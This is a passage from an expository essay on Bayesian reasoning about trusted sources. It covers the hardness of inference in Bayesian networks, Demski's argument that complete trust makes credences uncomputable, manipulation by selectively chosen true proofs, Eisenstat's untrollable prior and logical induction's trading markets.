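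Running the model forward remains easy. The listener can toss a coin to choose the kind of source, toss 100 more to set the switches, and write down what such a source would say. Inferring the source from its answers is hard. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* describes the simplest method, rejection sampling. The listener runs the model forward many times, discards every run that does not produce the answers she heard, and looks at what remains. If those answers were improbable under the model, she discards almost every run.

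The difficulty comes more from this improbability than from the number of claims. A single claim is easy to assess when a randomizer would make it half the time. But if the source had volunteered in one claim that all the clauses hold, and the listener thought a randomizer would say this only once in 2^110 times, she would face the same calculation as after 110 yeses.

### The general results

These difficulties also arise in Bayesian networks that don't involve switches or honesty. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Kwisthout uses a similar construction to turn any logical formula into a network. Each variable in the formula becomes a node that is true with probability 1/2, and each "and", "or" or "not" becomes a node that follows that operator's truth table. The last node is true with probability k/2^n, where n is the number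 of variables and k is the number of ways to assign them true or false that make the formula true. Determining whether this probability is above zero therefore also determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

When there is no evidence to take into account, approximating a probability is easier than deciding whether it is exactly zero. A listener can estimate the last node's probability to within 0.01 by running the network forward, as she did for the single question. But in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that with evidence, approximation is NP-hard too, for any guaranteed error below 1/2. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 1/2, and no quick method can guarantee a smaller error on every network unless every problem in NP has a quick method. Kwisthout notes that their proof needs only one observed variable and at most three arrows into each node. Huggins adds that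 much the same obstacle applies to randomized methods that only have to succeed with high probability.

Cognitive scientists who model people as Bayesians often accept that exact calculation is too slow and suppose that the mind approximates it. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij object that approximation is not enough to make the models workable. They note that finding the most probable explanation of some observations is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest. In the switches example, if the formula has solutions, the most probable explanation of the yeses is that the source is honest and the switches are in one of the satisfying arrangements. The listener would have to find such an arrangement to name that explanation.

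To defend their argument, Kwisthout and colleagues have to explain why approximate methods often run fast and give good answers. They reply that this happens on the inputs for which the problem is tractable. A modeller should therefore say what those inputs are and give reasons to think that people mostly face them. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, raises a more basic doubt about what it means to say that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another. He finds problems with each of three interpretations.

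A listener can always use a fast method if she gives up the guarantee. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* calls such methods "best effort" and mentions replacing the network with one that has no arrows. Separate updating is one such method. After the five yeses in the table, it would leave her trust in the source at 0.83, when the correct value is 0.

### When everyone is honest

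The computation can remain hard even when everyone is known to be honest. Hazła and colleagues study groups in which each person starts with some private evidence about a yes-or-no question. In every round, each person announces which answer she now thinks more likely, then updates on what her neighbours announce. Nobody lies, and everyone knows how everyone else reasons.

In the first round, a listener can add up her neighbours' evidence. By the second round, her neighbours have listened to people she cannot hear, and some may have listened to the same people. To know how much weight to give their opinions, she has to work out what could have led to them.

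Hazła and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard by building a group with two layers. Witnesses in the first layer each have one piece of evidence, for or against. Reporters in the second layer each hear two witnesses and announce "yes" if at least one of them favoured yes. The listener hears only the reporters, who all say yes. She can infer that every reporter heard at least one favourable witness, but not how many favourable witnesses there were. If the pairs overlap so that nearly all the witnesses must have been favourable, the evidence for yes is very strong. If fewer favourable witnesses could have produced the same reports, there were probably fewer, and one more person in the group supplies just enough evidence for no to outweigh the reports in that case.

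Finding the smallest set of witnesses that includes at least one from each pair is a hard problem called vertex cover, and even approximating the size of that set is hard. The listener should be nearly certain of yes in one case and of no in the other, but she has no quick way to tell which case she is in. The same is true in a second version of the model, where people announce their exact credences. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018) strengthens the result from NP-hardness to PSPACE-hardness, a more severe kind of intractability.

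### What makes the problem easier

Hazła and colleagues also identify groups in which the calculation is quick. In some, the listener directly hears everyone who has influenced the people she hears, so she doesn't have to infer any hidden influences. In others, only a fixed number of people can influence any one person, however large the group becomes.

For Bayesian networks in general, the corresponding restriction is on treewidth, which measures how far a network departs from a simple branching tree. Suppose there are 100 switches in a row, and the source says that at least one of switches 1 and 2 is on, at least one of 2 and 3, and so on. The listener can count the arrangements that fit by moving along the row and keeping two running totals, one for arrangements so far that end with a switch on and one for those that end with a switch off. After 99 steps she knows that about 9 × 10^20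 arrangements fit, and she can use Bayes' rule to calculate her credence in his honesty. When the claims pair switches from all over the row, two totals aren't enough, because she has to keep track of many switches together.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag report in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that inference takes time proportional to the network's size when treewidth is bounded. They also show that any method that is efficient for networks of arbitrary shape needs this bound, assuming that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case.

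Another way to keep the computation manageable is to avoid probabilities near 0 and 1. In 1997, Dagum and Luby found a fast randomized method for networks in which no variable's probabilities change by too large a factor when the variables it depends on change. A source who is right 99% of the time says yes 99 times as often when the answer is yes as when it is no. For a perfectly honest source this ratio is infinite, so the method does not apply. Huggins concludes that determinism causes the difficulty, and perfect honesty is a deterministic hypothesis. Even if the listener allows for occasional mistakes, approximation is still NP-hard unless the number of observations is also small, according to Kwisthout's survey.

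All these hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a quick method that works for every set of answers, but they don't show how often a listener will meet a set she can't judge quickly. Hazła and colleagues say that their hard examples need special networks and evidence that would almost never arise by chance. They leave open whether group decisions are also hard on average.

In the switches example, randomly chosen questions are usually easy. Suppose each question names three of 100 switches and a random position for each, and asks whether at least one is in the position named. An honest source will say no to about one question in eight, and every no tells the listener where three switches are. After 400 questions, his noes alone will reveal the positions of about three-quarters of the switches. A randomizer says no half the time, so within 40 questions he will almost certainly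 have implied that some switch is both on and off. The listener can catch him by comparing his noes, without solving any formula. Her task becomes hard when the source keeps saying yes to questions taken from a hard formula.

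## Why complete trust can make beliefs uncomputable

In the switches example, the only obstacle was time. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Abram Demski argued that complete trust can leave a Bayesian listener with credences that no program can compute, even when the source is so simple that she could always predict his next claim.

### Four conditions

Demski imagines a listener who hears a source make one claim after another without end. She might hope to satisfy four conditions.

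- *Rich hypothesis space.* She gives some probability to the source listing any set of statements that a program can list.
- *Belief in honesty.* For every statement X and every time t at which he might say it, P(X | he says X at time t) = 1.
- *Minimal consistency.* Every statement X has a negation, and P(X) + P(not X) is at most 1.
- *Computable beliefs.* A program can work out her credence in any statement to any precision.

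Demski claims that no Bayesian listener can satisfy all four, although each looks harmless alone.

The listener can limit the rich hypothesis space to sources whose next claim is quick to compute, so she doesn't have to keep up with sources far cleverer than she is. This excludes a source who recites the answers to the halting problem (the problem of determining which programs eventually stop) and one who has slightly more computing power than she has. A simple source can still list any set that a program can list, if he does it slowly. For example, he can repeat "1 = 1" while he looks for the next theorem, then announce the theorem when he finds it. A listener who runs the same program can predict every claim he makes.

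She can also compute the probability that the source begins with any particular sequence of claims. Suppose she numbers the quick programs and gives the first a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. For a sequence of a hundred claims, she runs each program for a hundred claims and adds up the probabilities of those that match. The first ten programs give her the answer to within a thousandth, because the rest have a total probability of less than that.

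The honesty condition is the complete-trust rule with a date attached.

Minimal consistency requires very little logic. A listener satisfies it if she gives 1/2 to both "2 + 2 = 4" and its negation, or 0 to both. Demski keeps the condition weak because a stronger one would make the result trivial. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) notes that coherent credences give probability 1 to every theorem, which already makes them uncomputable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that any computable beliefs about logic must leave something out.

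Read literally, the rich hypothesis space includes a source who says X and later says "not X". A completely trusting listener who heard both would give probability 1 to each, which violates minimal consistency whether or not her beliefs are computable, so she must treat such a source as impossible. This does not affect Demski's argument, which needs only one set of statements, the theorems of PA. If PA is consistent, that set never contains both a statement and its negation.

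Any three of the conditions can hold together. In the examples below, the listener predicts the source's claims with her weighted list of programs, each modified to stop producing claims instead of contradicting itself.

| Condition given up | Credences that satisfy the other three |
|---|---|
| Rich hypothesis space | She is sure that the source will stop after a million claims. Her credence in X is the probability that he says X before then. |
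| Belief in honesty | She gives every statement about the world a probability of 1/2, whatever he says. |
| Minimal consistency | She gives every statement about the world a probability of 1, and its negation too. |
| Computable beliefs | Her credence in X is the probability that he ever says X. |

The listener in the last row can still find lower bounds for her credences. She runs the programs for longer and longer, and whenever one of them prints X, she adds its probability to a running total. The total never falls, but she may never know how much further it will rise.

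### From one list to every theorem

Demski's argument concerns a source who lists the theorems of PA. Let L be a list of them in the order in which some program prints them, and let p be the listener's starting probability that the source will recite L forever. If his first n claims match L, Bayes' rule gives

P(he recites L forever | his first n claims match L) = p / P(his first n claims match L)

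The denominator shrinks towards p as n grows, because every source who will depart from L eventually does so and drops out. Her credence that he is reciting L therefore tends to 1.

Suppose p is 0.001, and the sources who match L for the first n claims but later depart from it have a total probability of 0.999/2ⁿ. Her credence that he is reciting L is then 0.51 after 10 matching claims, 0.80 after 12 and 0.999 after 20.

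After 12 claims, she thinks it at least 80% likely, for each theorem X of PA, that he will say X when he reaches it, since every theorem is somewhere on L. She also believes that X is true if he says it, so her credence in X must be at least 80%. This holds even for theorems he has not yet mentioned, including those whose shortest proof is extremely long.

A sentence is refutable if PA proves its negation. If X is refutable, "not X" is a theorem, so she gives it a credence of at least 0.80. Minimal consistency then limits her credence in X to at most 0.20.

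Now suppose that a program could compute her credences. Another program could use it to calculate each credence to within 0.1, then output "yes" if the result was above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. It would output "yes" for every theorem of PA and "no" for every sentence PA refutes. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, whatever it outputs for sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, and they call the set of theorems and the set of refutable sentences computably inseparable.

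The gap between 0.20 and 0.80 matters because, if credences in theorems were above 1/2 but could be arbitrarily close to it, a program working to a fixed precision might place some of them below 1/2.

The problem arises even if the source never recites a theorem. The listener's credence in X after 12 matching claims equals her starting credence that X is true and the first 12 claims match, divided by her starting credence that those claims match. A program that could compute both starting credences could also compute their ratio, so her starting credences are already uncomputable.

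### Why no program can separate them

The easiest way to see why complete trust can make beliefs uncomputable is through the consistent guessing problem, which Scott Aaronson named. It concerns programs that return "true", return "false" or run forever. As *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* explains, a consistent guesser takes any such program and always answers true or false. Its answer must match whatever the program returns, but can be either one if the program runs forever.

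Suppose that some program G were a consistent guesser. A programmer could then write a program D that runs G on D's own text and returns the opposite of G's answer. (Programs can reproduce their own text by a standard trick.) Because G always returns an answer, D does too, and the two answers always differ. This contradicts the assumption, so no program is a consistent guesser.

A program that separated the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences could be used as a consistent guesser. For any program M, the sentence "M returns true" can be written in the language of arithmetic. If M returns true, the steps of its calculation can be turned into a PA proof of the sentence. If M returns false, PA can prove that too, and so refutes the sentence. We could therefore guess what M returns by checking whether the separating program put the sentence with the theorems or with the refutable sentences.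 With the listener, we would check whether her credence in the sentence was above 1/2.

*Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* uses the consistent guessing problem to prove J. B. Rosser's stronger version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and credits Stephen Kleene's 1967 textbook with much the same argument.

Consistent guessing is less demanding than solving the halting problem, because a guesser may give any answer about a program that never stops. Aaronson asked whether it is strictly easier, meaning that no single program could solve the halting problem with the help of whatever consistent guesser it was given. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* shows that it is. A completely trusting listener therefore needs less than the ability to tell which programs stop, but still more than any program can compute.

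### Theorems in no particular order

Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and admits a gap in the argument. The rich hypothesis space gives some probability to the source listing the set of PA's theorems, but the argument requires a positive probability for one particular order, the list L. A listener might instead think that the source draws theorems at random, in a way that is certain to reach each of them eventually. Every particular endless sequence of draws could then have probability zero, as with endless sequences of coin tosses. If so, no list L would have a probability that could rise.

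The simplest repair is to require the listener to give positive probability to a single, efficiently computable hypothesis that eventually lists all the theorems of PA and nothing else. Demski describes such a hypothesis in reply to a question under the post. With this stronger condition, the argument works unchanged. A listener with the weighted list of programs meets the condition automatically.

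Lévy's zero-one law, a standard result in probability theory, makes the stronger condition unnecessary. It applies to any event that the complete record of the source's claims would settle. If such an event is going to happen, the listener's credence in it tends to 1 as she hears more of the record, except in cases with a total probability of zero. Suppose she gives a positive starting probability to the event that he says only theorems of PA and eventually says all of them. Then there is some finite series of claims he could start with that would raise her credence in this event above 0.80. After she hears those claims, for each theorem, her credence that he will eventually say it is at least 0.80, and the rest of the argument follows as before. This version assumes that her probabilities add up correctly over infinitely many possibilities, as they do in standard probability theory.

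### How far from computable

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* proves a related result that demands much more of the listener. She must assign probability 1 to every theorem of PA, and when PA proves that two statements cannot both be true, her credence that one or the other is true must exactly equal the sum of her credences in each.

Given such credences, a program could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order. At each step it would add the sentence or its negation to a growing set, choosing the first one it found that kept the probability of the whole set positive. The resulting set would be consistent, include every theorem of PA, and decide every sentence. Gödel's work shows that no program can produce such a set, so no program can compute the credences. Limit-computable credences are possible, but *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* dismisses them as useless in practice.

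That listener is certain of every theorem from the start, whereas Demski's listener knows almost no logic and gets all her confidence in theorems from trusting someone who might recite them.

Demski's conditions also keep her beliefs closer to being computable. If her credence in X is the probability that the source ever says X, a program can compute better and better lower bounds for it. This would be impossible if her credences in X and "not X" always had to add up to exactly 1, because a lower bound for "not X" would give an upper bound for X, and the two bounds would converge on her credence and make it computable. Minimal consistency lets the two credences add up to less than 1, which allows lower bounds without upper ones.

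*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* suggests looking for a middle ground in which the listener need not know every theorem. One idea is to require only that P(B | A, and A implies B) = 1. Like complete trust, this makes her certain of one thing given another and places no condition on what follows in the long run. If she is also certain of the axioms of PA and the basic laws of logic, it has much the same effect as complete trust. She would be certain of every theorem, because any proof in PA can be written as a chain of steps from A and "A implies B" to B. The requirement can give computable credences only if she has some doubt about the axioms or the laws of logic.

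The Gaifman condition is another natural demand, and it can make credences even harder to compute. It requires the credence in "every number has property F" to be the limit of the credences in "every number up to n has property F" as n grows. The listener who gave positive probability to perfect honesty treated "all his future claims are true" in the same way. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that a listener who is certain of PA's theorems and applies this condition to every statement of arithmetic must give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth. As in Gaifman and Snir's framework, no formula can then define her credences, so no program can even produce a series of guesses that converges on them. *Logical Induction* (2016) mentions an otherwise attractive prior from 2013 that Sawin and Demski showed has no computable approximation.

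Everyday cases of filtered evidence are seldom this bad. In 2023, *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* offered an everyday case in response to Demski. News sources belong to two opposed camps, and the reader does not know how reliable each source is. If either camp persuades her, she will believe most of its sources and disbelieve most of the other camp's. The essay claims that keeping rational opinions in this situation is numerically intractable and sometimes computationally impossible.

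Calculating the reasoner's credences could plausibly be intractable, because it may be hard to work out when the balance of reports should make her switch camps. But if she has finitely many reports about finitely many possible events, and her model gives a computable probability to each combination, she could calculate her credences given enough time. A commenter asked for a mathematical definition of the network and a proof, and the claim that her credences are uncomputable would certainly need both.

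### Whether honesty is to blame

In the comments under Demski's post, Rohin Shah argued that the problem came from assuming that the listener could reason now about all the outputs of a process that never ends, not from honesty. Whether or not the source is honest, she can't update perfectly on his having said X, because she can't have a perfect model of him.

Suppose the listener has a credence in the undated statement "he will say X at some time". After 12 claims that match L, this credence is at least 0.80 if X is a theorem. It is at most 0.20 if X is refutable, because a source who recites L never says anything refutable. These credences already separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, and the calculation assumes neither honesty nor minimal consistency.

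However, a listener who does not trust the source can avoid such credences. She can consider only dated claims, such as "his 500th claim will be X", and work out their probabilities by running her programs for 500 claims. A listener who trusts him completely cannot avoid them, because her credence in X must be at least as high as the probability that he will ever say it. Her beliefs about numbers therefore depend on an uncomputable question about the source, even if she never asks it. The question is uncomputable without trust too, but then it affects only her beliefs about the source.

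Demski replied to Shah that each condition, on its own, is compatible with the listener having a perfect model of the source among her hypotheses. Shah then suggested rephrasing his point: to update perfectly on the source saying X, the listener would need to know why he said it, which in the worst case could require knowing everything he will ever say.

Demski accepted this and said that the post was meant more for orthodox Bayesians than for people who already knew the difficulties of logical uncertainty. For the second group, he thought it would be better to present the result as a limit on extending Sam Eisenstat's "untrollable" prior, which resists manipulation by someone choosing which proofs to show. Vanessa Kosoy attributed the problem to the combination of conditions and proposed using hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

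### A listener who doesn't recognise the theorems

The same discussion raised another possible way out, in which the listener is confident that the source is listing the theorems of PA but is wrong about what the theorems are. For example, if T is a theorem he has not mentioned yet, she might give a probability of 0.01 to his saying T and 0.99 to his saying "not T".

Demski answered that the hypothesis she has become confident in is a particular program, which fixes every claim the source will make. If this program prints T as its 10,000th claim, the hypothesis implies that the source's 10,000th claim will be T. If her credence in the hypothesis is above 1/2, her credence in anything it implies must also be above 1/2. This holds even if she doesn't know that the list consists of theorems and has never heard of PA.

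A person can believe that a program is running without knowing what it will print, just as she can trust a calculator to do a long multiplication correctly without knowing the answer. Demski points out that the Bayesian notion of belief doesn't allow this. A Bayesian listener who is certain of a hypothesis must already be certain of everything it implies, even if she hasn't worked it out. The argument applies to listeners whose credences always obey the rules of probability, and a listener who breaks those rules in the right places can avoid its conclusion. In the same discussion, Demski compared the problem to representing a reasoner who depends on a calculator or a notepad, because she too needs resources outside her own mind.

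### When honesty is only a possibility

A listener's credences do not become computable just because she refuses to accept complete trust as a rule. A cautious listener might instead give perfect honesty a probability of 1%, as in the example where she checked a source's claims against the facts, and update that probability on the evidence.

Let H be the hypothesis that the source is perfectly honest. Given H, she must believe whatever he says, so her credences given H satisfy the honesty condition. Suppose they also satisfy minimal consistency and leave some probability for his reciting L. After enough matching claims, P(X | H and the claims so far) will be above 0.80 whenever X is a theorem and below 0.20 whenever X is refutable. This conditional credence is a ratio of two of her starting credences, so those two credences cannot both be computable for every X. This holds for any prior in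 H above zero.

The same holds if H is a symbol she has added to her language so that she doesn't need a truth predicate. Adding the symbol avoids the obstacle posed by Tarski's theorem, but Demski's problem remains.

She can still test the source's honesty. Suppose he has made 100 claims and she has checked them all. Under H, all 100 had to be true. To update her credence in H, she also needs the probability that he would make those claims if he were honest, and the probability of the claims and her check results if he were not. She can choose a prior that makes these probabilities computable. But she may be unable to compute what his honesty implies about statements he has not yet made, because some of them may be far down his list.

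### Room for mistakes

Nobody is right every time, and a listener can also mishear. Suppose she allows for this by giving each claim a small probability ε of being false, the same for every claim. The honesty condition then becomes

P(X | his claims so far, and he later says X) ≥ 1 − ε

Let c be her credence that he is reciting L. For every theorem X, she gives probability at least (1 − ε)c to his saying X and X being true, so her credence in X is at least (1 − ε)c. If (1 − ε)c is above 1/2, then by minimal consistency her credence in every refutable sentence is at most 1 − (1 − ε)c, which is below 1/2. Her credences therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, as before.

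The condition is c > 1 / (2(1 − ε)). Since c tends to 1 as more claims match L, she will meet it for any error rate below one half. The last column of the table uses the earlier example, where her starting credence in L was 0.001.

| Error rate ε | Credence in L must be above | Matching claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 0.556 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 0.667 | 11 |
| 0.40 | 0.833 | 13 |
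| 0.49 | 0.980 | 16 |

If she thinks each claim has a 49% chance of being false, she needs only six more matching claims than if she thought the chance was 1%.

The calculation depends on the error rate staying below one half after she has heard the start of the list. She might expect sources in general to be right 90% of the time but think that anyone who recites L is only guessing. Her trust would then collapse as she became surer that he was reciting L, and the argument would fail. But she also could not use him to learn about the theorems, which was her purpose.

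To keep her credences computable without dismissing the source altogether, she has to trust some of his claims less than others. If her credence were at least 0.51 in all but finitely many theorems, a programmer could write the exceptions into the separating program by hand, so her credence must be below 0.51 in infinitely many theorems. Suppose she has heard 20 matching claims, so that her credence in L is 0.999. For each of those theorems, (1 − ε) × 0.999 must be less than 0.51, so ε must be greater than 0.48. She must therefore treat infinitely many of the claims on his list as barely more reliable than a coin toss, although she is almost certain that he will make them and has never known him to be wrong.

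Her doubts could depend on how hard a claim is or how late it comes. For example, she might fully trust any claim that arrives within a deadline set by its length, say 2ᵏ steps for a statement of k symbols, and give any later claim probability 1/2. To calculate her credence in X, she runs each of her programs up to the deadline and checks whether it has printed X or its negation. A program can do this, though it takes a long time for long statements.

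The drawback is that if he says X just after the deadline, she must keep giving it a probability of 1/2, although she would have believed him a moment earlier. She can't avoid this by planning to believe late claims as they come in. A Bayesian's starting credences already determine how she will respond to anything she might hear, so a plan to believe every claim on hearing it is the same as complete trust, and it makes those starting credences uncomputable.

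## Learning from a source under logical uncertainty

A listener who tries to avoid the question of trust by accepting only claims with correct proofs can still be manipulated if she conditions on each claim as a fact, even though each one is certain. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows this with a source who proves everything he says but can push a listener's credence in an open question up or down as far as he likes. Eisenstat's prior resists this by treating each proof as an announcement, and logical induction does so by giving up ordinary conditioning.

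### How true proofs can mislead

The listener in Demski's argument has computable credences that follow the rules of probability for "and", "or" and "not", and she gives every theorem of PA a probability above 0. Let x be a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, and suppose her credence in it is 0.5.

The source looks for a theorem t for which the reasoner's P(t | x) is about 1/2 or less. He can always find one. If P(t | x) were at least 0.51 for every theorem t, then P(s | x) would be at most 0.49 for every refutable sentence s, and a program could use her credences to separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do.

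He then announces "x implies t". PA proves this because t is a theorem, and every statement implies a theorem. The listener updates on the implication without learning that t is a theorem. If P(t | x) is exactly 1/2, she began with a probability of 0.25 for "x and t", 0.25 for "x but not t", and 0.5 for "not x". The implication rules out only "x but not t", so her credence in x falls to 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. In general, updating on the implication multiplies her odds on x by P(t | x).

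The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, a result called the Banach–Tarski paradox. Learning of this implication may lower someone's belief in the axiom.

To raise her credence in x, the source announces "not x implies t", where t is a theorem to which she gives a credence of at most 1/2 if x is false. He needs a new theorem each time, and he can always find one because her updated credences still meet all of Demski's conditions. The table assumes that her credence in each theorem he uses, conditional on x being false, is exactly 1/2.

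| What the source proves next | Odds on x afterwards | Credence in x |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 consequences of x | 1 to 8 | 0.11 |
| 6 consequences of "not x" | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 10 consequences of x | 1 to 128 | 0.008 |
| 14 consequences of "not x" | 128 to 1 | 0.992 |

He can go on like this forever, since PA will never prove or disprove x. He could also choose a theorem with a very long proof and keep her credence in it near 0 until someone found the proof. Demski credits this version of the argument mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

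The listener has made the Monty Hall mistake of conditioning on a fact and ignoring how she came to hear it. One possible fix is to condition on "PA proves that x implies t" instead of on the implication itself, but Demski shows that this also fails for a wide class of sentences. Another is to predict what the source will say next, since hearing what she expected should hardly change her beliefs.

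*You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016) rules this out with a source who doesn't even need to search. He goes through all the theorems of PA in some simple order, t₁, t₂ and so on, and announces that x implies each of them. After n announcements he has multiplied the odds on x by

P(t₁ and t₂ and … and tₙ | x)

If this number stayed above some positive value forever, then after enough announcements her credence in every theorem, given x, would be above 0.80. That would again let a program separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. The number must therefore shrink to 0, and so must her credence in x. This holds even if she has far more computing power than the source and the pattern in his announcements is obvious.

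Demski's main concern was that a mathematician searching for proofs alone might mislead herself, even without a hostile source. She also finds proofs in some order, and a bad order could do the same damage.

### Modelling the announcement

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes a computable prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that no order of proofs can manipulate in this way. Every sentence gets a positive sampling weight, and the weights add up to 1. The listener imagines drawing sentences at random according to these weights, forever, and keeping each one unless it contradicts those she has already kept. Her credence in a sentence is the probability that she ever keeps it.

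"Contradicts" here means contradiction by truth tables, which treat a sentence such as "every number has property F" as a single unit. A program can check for such contradictions, but no program can always tell whether a set of sentences contradicts PA.

Demski had already proposed a prior based on random sentences. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list of sentences as the source's announcements, in order. If the source's fifth theorem is X, the listener adds X to what she knows and also conditions on "the fifth sentence on the list is X", which specifies when the source announced it.

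After the source has made some announcements, the reasoner's credence in x is the probability that further random draws would settle x as true. Announcing "x implies t" lowers this probability, because a later draw of "not t" would now refute x. But this only happens if "not t" is drawn before x, and the source soon runs out of theorems for which that is likely.

For example, suppose x and "not x" each have a sampling weight of 0.1. The sentences t₁ and "not t₁" have 0.2 each, t₂ and its negation 0.1 each, t₃ and its negation 0.05 each, and so on, halving each time. This leaves negligible weight for all other sentences, including the implications. The source announces that x implies t₁, then that x implies t₂, then that x implies t₃. The middle column of the table is for a listener who starts with the same credences about x and the t's but conditions on the implications as bare facts.

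| Implications announced | Credence in x, conditioning on the facts | Credence in x, Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.20 |

The sampling weights guarantee a minimum for the values in the last column. In her model, as long as x is open, the next sentence on the list will be x with probability at least 0.1 and "not x" with probability at least 0.1. Her credence in x must therefore stay between 0.1 and 0.9 until the source settles the question, whatever else he proves. These limits hold even though her model of him is quite wrong, since he chooses his theorems and she assumes he draws them at random.

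The same weights make her credences computable. Each draw settles x with probability at least 0.2, so the probability that x is still unsettled after 21 draws is below 1%. A program can work through the possible runs of 21 draws, skip the very improbable ones, and compute her credence to within about 1%. The completely trusting listener of the previous section had no such limit on the number of draws to consider, because the source she imagined might say X after any length of time, or never.

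Her credences also converge, even in sentences the source never settles. For any sentence x, she can pick a finite set of sentences with so much of the total weight that random draws would almost certainly settle x before any draw fell outside the set. Those sentences have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so the source eventually rules out every combination he ever will. After that, his announcements can hardly change her credence in x. Its limit depends on which theorems he ever announces, not on their order. If he eventually announces every theorem of PA, her limiting credences are fully coherent and give each theorem probability 1.

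A comment under *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that this protection is limited. Because the weights add up to 1, at most a hundred sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For all the others, the guarantee does not prevent a source from pushing the listener's credence below 0.01 and back up. The listener can protect any finite set of sentences, but not all of arithmetic.

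### What Eisenstat's listener cannot learn

Demski showed that four conditions are incompatible, and this listener gives up one of them, the rich hypothesis space. She is certain that the source will eventually announce every sentence or its negation, so she assigns probability 0 to the hypothesis that he recites only the theorems of PA.

She also learns very little from patterns, because she regards each announcement as a fresh draw. In Demski's words, the prior "doesn't believe in hidden rules". If there is a law behind the announcements, she expects the source to announce the law itself. Suppose the source proves that the first thousand numbers have some property F. She still has little reason to expect that number 1,001 has F, unless he has also announced a sentence that connects one number with the next.

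She believes the source of proofs completely because the design requires it, not because of his record. Suppose he starts to report on a calculator that prints sentences of arithmetic. For each of a thousand different sentences X, he proves that the calculator printed X and then proves X. She would like to conclude that she can rely on the calculator for the next sentence, but the calculator's reliability is a hidden rule.

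*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, posted in February 2018, proposes a way for her to learn such rules. She also draws constraints at random. A constraint is a program that reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. For example, a constraint that represents trust in the calculator rejects every list that contains both "the calculator printed X" and "not X". She discards any constraint that rejects the sentences she has heard, and the remaining constraints influence which sentences she expects next.

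The constraint represents the calculator's honesty without predicting what it will print. The reasoner only has to check X against the printouts already on the list, which is quick. If she instead used a hypothesis that lists everything the calculator will ever print, she would have to wait for an unknown time to see whether X was among the outputs.

An update at the end of the post describes a flaw: a constraint can reach a state where it rejects both X and "not X". The trust constraint would do this if the list came to include both the claim that the calculator had printed X and the claim that it had printed "not X". The listener has to discard a constraint when that happens. According to the update, she would be almost certain that one constraint of this kind had held so far and would eventually fail. She could act on it today but could not believe that it held without exception. The post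 suggests a possible repair, leaving out the runs of draws that get stuck and rescaling the rest. Its author reported that this could be kept computable but had not yet written up the proof.

### Prices and traders

Eisenstat's listener is still a Bayesian. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), Demski had asked whether such a reasoner needs to be one. (GLS is a logic of provability that he had been using as a standard for credences.) After a Bayesian sees a proof, her credences must equal her earlier credences conditional on seeing it. Demski compares this with a weaker requirement, that she would defer to her later credences if she knew what they were, which is the Reflection principle applied to her future self. The two requirements are equivalent only if she can predict exactly how she will react to each proof. A bounded reasoner often can't, because working out her reaction may take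 more computation than she can do today.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al.) describes a reasoner that learns from proofs without conditioning on them. Each day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and this price is its credence in the sentence. Traders may buy or sell shares in the sentence at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

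A source of proofs, which the paper calls a deductive process, adds sentences to a public list every day. By day n, for instance, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that places orders each day after looking at the prices so far. It must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to prepare its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary smoothly with the prices. Without this rule, a trader could buy a sentence whenever its price was below 0.5 and sell it otherwise, so there might be no price at which it placed no order.

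A trader's holdings on a given day have a value under each assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the public list under truth tables. The trader exploits the market if, across all days and all these assignments, its losses never exceed some fixed sum but its gains have no upper limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

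Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has put at most $5 at risk. Because each share it buys after that is certain to be worth $1, it gains 50 cents a day forever, so such prices violate the criterion.

Garrabrant and his colleagues prove that a program can compute prices that satisfy the criterion for any source of proofs whose output a program can generate. For any one trader, they can find prices at which it would not trade. They combine the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and set each day's prices so that the combined trader would not trade.

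The criterion also prevents the troll from manipulating the price of x forever. If his proofs kept moving it between 0.11 and 0.89, a trader could buy below 0.2 and sell above 0.8, making at least 60 cents on every swing and never risking more than 20. Since no trader can do this forever, the price of every sentence must converge, whatever order the proofs arrive in, though there is no limit on how many swings may happen first.

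### Trust as a trading strategy

A second source can make claims without proofs, and the proof source then slowly confirms or refutes those claims. A trader can express trust in the second source by buying a share of X whenever that source claims X.

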